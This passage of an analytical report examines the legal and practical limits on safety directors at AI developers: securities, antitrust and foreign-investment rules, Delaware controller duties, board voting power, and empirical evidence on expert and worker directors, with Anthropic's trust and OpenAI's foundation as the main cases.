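| Ownership disclosure | More than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares | Crossing 5%, alone or as a group | File a short Schedule 13G if passive, or a detailed Schedule 13D if seeking influence over control |
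| Short-swing trading | More than 10% of a class of a listed company's shares, or any stake for a director | Buying and selling within six months | Pay the profit to the company |
| Merger notification | Voting shares worth more than about $134 million in 2026 | Buying shares without a valid exemption | Notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days |
| Foreign-investment review | Any stake, if the holder is foreign | Getting a board seat, observer seat or nomination right at a sensitive US business | Possibly file in advance, and accept conditions or sell if ordered |

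**Disclosure.** A passive investor with 6% of a company can use Schedule 13G, a short disclosure form. If it decides to run a candidate for the board, it will normally have to switch to Schedule 13D within five business days and describe its plans. In February 2025, SEC staff wrote that an investor may also lose the right to use the short form, even if it isn't running a candidate, if it tells managers it will vote against directors unless the company adopts its recommendations. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say. The rule makes large index funds reluctant to threaten a board over AI safety, though they can still explain their views and then vote.

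Shareholders who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares count as a group and must add up their holdings. If three pension funds with 2% each agree to run a safety candidate, they have 6% and must file together. The SEC said in 2023 that shareholders may exchange views and meet managers together without forming a group, provided they don't commit to a course of action. A foundation can therefore ask pension funds what they think of its candidate, but should take legal advice before asking them to promise their votes.

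The 10% rule on trading applies even if the holder knew nothing confidential. If the holder buys a million shares at $80 and sells them three months later at $95, it owes the company $15 million. The rule may also apply to a holder with a smaller stake if a court decides that its director sat on the board as its representative. A foundation that places its own employee on a board should plan to hold its shares for a long time.

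Merger notification law requires notice of large purchases of voting shares as well as whole-company mergers. An investor that holds no more than 10% of a company is exempt if it is buying solely as an investment. Planning to nominate a director rules out the exemption because it shows an intention to influence business decisions. The antitrust agencies have also treated serving on the board and submitting certain shareholder proposals as inconsistent with passive investment.

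An investor that loses the exemption doesn't have to sell the shares it already holds, but it must give notice before buying more. In 2016 the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a claim that it had wrongly relied on the exemption while trying to influence two oil services companies.

At a giant company, the threshold a safety foundation is most likely to reach is the $134 million one for filing a merger notice. That amount would buy less than 0.005% of Amazon, while a 5% stake would cost about $140 billion. Engine No. 1's stake in ExxonMobil, worth $40 million to $50 million, would have fallen below every threshold in the table that applies to an American investor. A foundation that buys $100 million of shares can still run a candidate without filing a merger notice, and a larger stake would add almost nothing to its share of the vote.

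Private developers usually have no shares registered with the SEC, so the 5% and 10% rules don't apply to them, but the merger rule does. A foundation paying $150 million for 15% of a start-up would probably have to notify the agencies and wait before completing the purchase.

**Foreign investment.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review foreign investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A large AI developer will probably have at least one of these. CFIUS can review even a tiny investment that doesn't bring control if the investor gets a board or observer seat, the right to nominate someone to one, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

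A foundation based in Switzerland could therefore buy 1% of an American developer without trouble, but could face a review if it asked for a board observer. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rules on these smaller investments. Other foreign foundations might do better to support an American shareholder that nominates the director, though giving it money in exchange for influence over the seat could again expose them to a review.

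### One expert, one competing board

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, bans a person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, to stop competitors from coordinating through a shared director. It exempts small companies and pairs of companies whose competing sales are very small. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the companies' products increasingly overlapped and the FTC was looking into the connection.

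The ban on serving on competing boards makes safety seats harder to fill when qualified people are scarce. Eight competing developers that each want two safety directors need 16 people, but eight would be enough if each could serve on two boards. The ban also prevents a director who learns at one company how to recognise a badly designed test from joining a rival's board as well and applying the lesson there.

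If two companies start competing after a director has joined both boards, the statute generally gives her a year to leave one of them. This is a real possibility in AI, where suppliers and customers of model developers often begin building models themselves. An expert who sits on the boards of a model developer and a chip maker, for example, may have to leave one if the chip maker starts selling models.

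The federal antitrust agencies argue that the ban also covers a firm that places two different people on competing boards to represent it, although few courts have ruled on this theory. In January 2025 they argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies can't escape the ban by using a board observer. A foundation that wants safety directors at both OpenAI and Google would take a considerable risk by putting its own staff on both boards. It would be safer to recommend independent people and give them no instructions. If its directors at two developers agreed that both companies should delay their next models, the agencies might treat this as an illegal agreement between competitors, even if the motive was safety.

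The ban doesn't clearly cover every kind of oversight. An expert can sit on one company's board while advising a government testing institute or evaluating another company's models from outside, as long as she keeps both companies' secrets. A trustee of Anthropic's trust isn't a director of Anthropic, so she arguably could join a competitor's board, though the agencies could reply that she helps choose most of Anthropic's directors. Paul Christiano had left the trust before he joined the OpenAI Foundation, so his appointment didn't test whether a current trustee could join a competitor's board.

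### Does a trust or foundation owe a controller's duties?

Ordinary shareholders can vote purely in their own interest. Pollman and Will (2025), in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*, explain that Delaware makes an exception for controlling shareholders, who owe fiduciary duties to the company and the other shareholders in limited circumstances. For years it was hard to predict who counted as a controlling shareholder. Some judges looked mainly at votes, while others also considered a shareholder's influence over the business and found control at lower levels of ownership. Bainbridge, in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, warned that this trend could lead courts to find that someone who owned no shares was a controller.

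That would have worried a safety foundation with a small stake and a persuasive director. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature adopted a more formal definition, which *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) describes as a response to critics of the broader approach. Under section 144 in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a controlling shareholder is someone who, together with affiliates and associates:

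1. owns or controls a majority of the votes in the general election of directors, or in the election of directors who hold a majority of the board's votes;
2. has a right to choose and cause the election of a majority of the board; or
3. has at least a third of the relevant votes, along with authority over the management of the business that gives it power equivalent to a majority shareholder's.

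A foundation with 5% of the votes and one of nine board seats meets none of these tests. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments, including their application to earlier transactions, as WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's trust seems to meet the first test, even though it has no claim on the profits, because its share lets it elect a majority of the board. The vacancy in 2026 left the trust's directors with only half the board's votes, but the trust could have filled the seat, so it probably met the second test throughout. The founders' company also has 50.1% of the general votes, which are used to elect the other three directors, so Anthropic may have two controlling shareholders at once. The OpenAI Foundation is a simpler case because it appoints OpenAI's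 whole board.

(Nasdaq's "controlled company" label is a separate matter. The Standard reports that the trust's power over the board gives Anthropic that status, and that the company used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.)

A controller's duties matter most when it does business with the company or gets a benefit that other shareholders don't share. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that approval by either an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders now protects most such deals. A deal that takes a listed company private needs both approvals to be protected. Without such approval, the controller can still defend a deal by proving it was fair.

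These rules pose little risk to Anthropic's trust because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and the trust would rarely make deals with it. The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the company gives it free staff and access to models. If the two changed those terms, they would want at least two disinterested directors to approve the change. But nearly all the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, and a court might doubt that they could negotiate against it. Asking the other shareholders for approval would avoid this problem, but it would also give investors such as Microsoft some bargaining power.

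A controlling shareholder can owe duties to the company and its other shareholders even when it only votes. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), Laster held that a controller who uses its votes to change the existing state of affairs must not harm them knowingly or through gross negligence. The controller in that case thought that a committee of directors was about to destroy the company's value by liquidating its main business, so he removed two of the directors and changed the bylaws to make the plan harder to carry out. Laster found that he had met the standard because he had acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and had not gone too far.

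Anthropic's trustees might do something similar if they replaced a director who kept voting for releases they considered reckless. Shareholders could argue that the trustees knew the change would cost the company billions. The trustees would reply that a PBC's directors must also consider the public, and that the trust exists to make sure they do. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees must ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and a commitment to the people it affects. That should help them, but PBC law defines the duties of directors, not those of a controlling shareholder.

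Under the 2025 amendments, a controlling shareholder no longer has to pay damages for carelessness alone, but can still owe them for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. The trustees would be in a strong position if they had read the test results, taken advice and recorded why they thought the director was failing in the job. A lawsuit might still seek to reverse the replacement, and the model could be on sale before the court ruled.

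## What one or two safety directors can change

A safety director on a board of seven has one vote, which decides the result only when the other six directors split three to three. If each of the six voted at random, 20 of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes would be even splits, so her vote would decide the result about 31% of the time.

Real directors don't vote at random. If four of the other six always vote together, they have a majority, and the safety director's vote never decides the outcome. Her vote also rarely decides it if the others lean strongly the same way. If each of the six independently favours a release with probability p, the chance that they split evenly and leave her the deciding vote is 20p³(1 − p)³, which is 8% when p is 0.8 and 1.5% when p is 0.9.

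A second safety director helps a lot, because two who vote together decide the result whenever exactly two or three of the other five directors favour the release.

| How the other directors vote | One safety director decides | Two voting together decide |
|---|---|---|
| Each at random | 31% | 62.5% |
| Each for release with probability 0.8 | 8% | 26% |
| Three as a bloc, the rest at random | 12.5% | 25% |
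| Four as a bloc | 0% | 0% |

A group needs four of the seven votes to be sure of winning. Anthropic's trust elects four directors, but Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of those appointments, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*. That could leave the trust one vote short.

A lone director will therefore rarely win by voting. She can do more before a vote, by learning things the other directors don't know and using them to change another director's mind.

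### Getting information and using it

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives a safety director the right to inspect the company's records. Before a release, she should ask for the full test reports, the log of safety incidents, and a list of tests that staff planned but never ran. The right covers only documents, so it doesn't let her question a researcher or try the model. If the company refuses her request, she has to go to court, and the company may release the model before the judge rules.

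For a director, filtered reports are a bigger problem than outright refusals to share information. Suppose the testers write forty pages, their manager cuts them to six, and the chief executive's office gives the board one paragraph saying the model passed. Everyone may have been honest, but the paragraph leaves out the testers' doubts, and the director doesn't know there is anything more to ask for. A rule that full reports always go to a board committee would protect her better than a right to request them.

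A safety director can ask questions at board meetings and have the answers recorded in the minutes. A head of research who has to state for the record that the testers had enough time will probably check first. The other directors also have a reason to listen, because shareholders who sue over the board's oversight may obtain the minutes. But company lawyers often keep minutes short, and an hour of argument can be recorded as "the board discussed safety testing". She should therefore send her questions in writing before the meeting and read the draft minutes before approving them.

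Directors may settle a decision before the board meets. The chief executive can phone five directors on Sunday and have their agreement before a meeting on Tuesday. Delaware law gives the sixth a modest defence, because a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. By refusing to sign, she can force the others to meet and hear her objections. She can't stop the chief executive's calls, but she can phone the other directors herself, ideally before the chief executive does.

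A safety director's vote is more likely to be decisive on a committee than on the full board. On a committee of three, her vote decides the result half the time if the other two members vote at random. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had only two members in October 2026, according to The Standard, so under Delaware's default rules it could make decisions only if both agreed. If she chairs the committee, she can also set the agenda and invite the people who ran the tests. The board can take away this influence by moving her to another committee or by limiting hers to making recommendations.

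The people who ran the tests are a safety director's best source of information, provided they can talk to her without their managers present. She should meet them regularly, because if she meets them privately only in a crisis, everybody will know who has complained. Close contact with staff also matters if she has to confront the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman but lacked the employees' support.

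In many industries, a director can also turn to a chief risk officer or to internal auditors, who check whether the company follows its own rules. AI developers mostly don't promise to have such people. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, with 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

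Outside evaluators could partly fill the gap. Anthropic has promised to let some of them work inside the company, and Zvi Mowshowitz expects it to keep that promise whether or not its competitors do the same. A safety director should ask that the evaluators report to a board committee as well as to the managers. If the managers choose the evaluators, set their questions and receive the only copy of the results, the board will learn little.

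### Dissent and resignation

When persuasion fails, a director can vote no and have her reasons recorded. A six-to-one vote doesn't stop a release, but the other directors will know that they will look bad if the model causes the harm she described. Her confidentiality duties normally prevent her from publishing her objections. Anthropic's trustees have more opportunity to speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from them, and the company plans to publish a report every year.

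Dissenting alone is unpleasant, and colleagues may stop telling things to a director who does it often. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group about 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they made only about a quarter as many mistakes. This suggests that a second safety director would make it easier for the first to dissent, as well as adding a vote. The effect may be weaker on a board, since directors aren't strangers and the right answer is much less obvious than the length of a line.

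Resigning is a director's last resort, and federal rules give it more force at a listed company. If she resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days and include any letter she has written about it. If she thinks the description is wrong, she can send another letter, which the company must also publish.

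These rules don't help if a director agrees to say she is leaving to spend more time with her family, and they don't apply at most private companies. She can resign only once, and the remaining directors will usually choose her successor. If a trust or foundation appointed her, her resignation does less harm to safety, because the same body can replace her with someone who shares her concerns.

### Evidence from finance, German companies and ice cream

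No study has measured what safety directors do at AI developers, because there have been too few of them. The closest evidence is on directors with financial expertise and worker-elected directors.

Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha's *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005) compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 of similar size in the same industries that had not. Companies with an independent financial expert on the board or its audit committee were less likely to have issued a correction. The independence of the board as a whole made no measurable difference. Corrections were more common at companies whose chief executive belonged to the founding family.

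The result supports putting a real expert on the board. But careful companies may both recruit experts and keep honest accounts, in which case the experts deserve less of the credit. Accounting also has detailed rules and outside auditors, so an expert who finds a mistake can prove it. A safety director who thinks a test for deceptive behaviour was inadequate will often have to rely on her own judgment.

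The kind of expertise seems to matter as well. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005) looked at share prices when 702 outside directors joined audit committees. Prices rose on average when the new member was an accounting expert, but not when the member had more general financial experience, such as running a company. These price changes reflect what investors expected, not what the directors did. Share prices would also be a poor way to judge a safety director, because a company's shares might fall if it appointed someone likely to delay a profitable model.

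Adding experts to a board may not make a company more cautious. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) studied US bank holding companies and found that those with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks did slightly better than others during the boom and much worse once it ended. The researchers considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would agree with them, and found that this didn't explain the pattern.

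They argue that the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Banks that wanted to take more risk may also have recruited more experts, which a study of this kind can't fully rule out. The same could happen at an AI developer. A director who understands a model well may be more confident that the company can handle it, and may help the managers argue for releasing it. We can't tell from the study how an expert would behave if she had joined the board because she was worried.

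Experts may also serve someone else's interests. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008) found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards. The extra money went mainly to creditworthy companies with poor investment opportunities. A director whose laboratory depends on a developer's computers, or who hopes to work for a competitor, has a similar conflict of interest.

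Worker directors are a better test of motivation, because they join a board to represent a group whose interests differ from the shareholders'. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a change in German law. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, whatever their size. Those founded later were exempt if they had fewer than 500 employees. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change should otherwise be much alike, so comparing them is far more convincing than comparing companies that chose their own directors.

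The worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, even at companies free to set their own pay, and they didn't increase the workers' share of the company's income. Companies with worker directors invested at least as much as the others, so the fear that such directors would drive investment away seems wrong.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a third of a board can change what a company does. The smallest German supervisory boards have three members, so a third of one is a single person. But a supervisory board mostly appoints and oversees the managers and may rarely consider wages, whereas an AI developer's board can vote on a particular release. Shareholders and workers also disagree about wages because what one side gains the other loses, but a safety director's colleagues may sometimes want to avoid a disaster as much as she does and just not have seen the evidence.

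When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. The independent board sued, but the sale stood. A safety committee that could block a release but not a licensing deal might lose in much the same way if the company let a partner release the model.

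### What is known about AI developers

Outside ratings of AI developers' governance are low. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, so most developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. The frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, which is the first thing a safety director would need to know.

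These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a developer's conduct may be better or worse than its promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a wider range of their conduct. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. Neither rating shows that Anthropic's trust or directors are responsible for its results, because the company's founders already cared about safety and might have written the same policies with any board.

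The most specific claim about the trust's influence is that the trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, according to a September 2026 press report. The report relied on an unnamed source, so readers can't tell whether the claim came from a trustee, an employee, or someone who wanted the trust to look effective shortly before Anthropic listed its shares.

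The dates are consistent with the claim but don't confirm it. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in April and tightly restricted access to it. CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reports that about 200 organisations had access, including the US government. On June 9 Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which refuses risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which doesn't have those guardrails.

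The trust's votes probably had little to do with the restriction. Its directors gained a majority on the board on April 14, at most about two weeks before Anthropic announced the limited release, and lost it before the public version came out. If the trustees influenced the decision, they most likely did so by giving advice, which is plausible because Anthropic has shown trustees its reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before a release. Anthropic (2026) also describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

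But encouraging a company is much easier than stopping it. Anthropic's managers at first considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, so the trustees may have encouraged them to do what they would have done anyway. A restriction the managers had opposed would be better evidence of the trustees' influence. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors apply a similar test by asking whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

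Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee requested at OpenAI is stronger evidence, because a named person gave it in court. But the company didn't resist, so the same question remains open.

### Does a safety director just make the company look good?

Critics argue that a safety director may do more for a company's reputation than for its conduct. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes this complaint about the trust. Anthropic mostly cites the trust as a reason to believe the company can put safety ahead of profit, but has not shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

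A director's good name could do considerable harm if it helped the company avoid outside control. Suppose a developer runs a 2% risk of a serious accident each year, and a safety director reduces this to 1.9%. If legislators decide that her presence makes a new law unnecessary, and that law would have reduced the risk to 1%, the public would have been safer without her.

A safety director's defenders can answer that a company that benefits from her reputation has something to lose if she leaves. Before a stock market listing or a vote on new regulation, a threat to resign might win a delay that her vote couldn't. If she had declined the seat, the company would have given it to someone else, probably someone less concerned about safety.

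The strength of this answer depends on whether anyone important is paying attention. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the company listed, and DT Next reports that few of their questions were about its governance. Investors who don't care that a safety director has joined probably won't care much when she leaves. Employees and legislators might, and a company that depends on a few researchers has good reason to worry about what those researchers think.

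Critics are mostly right that a director who joins without asking for anything gives the company her reputation on the first day and may get no influence in return. A director has more bargaining power before she accepts than afterwards, so she should settle her terms then, including private meetings with safety staff. She can also limit how much the company benefits from her reputation by stating publicly, as Paul Christiano did, that joining is not an endorsement.

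A safety director should decide in advance what would make her resign, and tell someone she trusts outside the company without revealing anything confidential. Otherwise she may accept one small compromise after another because each seems too minor to resign over. If after two years she can't think of a decision that went differently because she was there, she should probably give up the seat.
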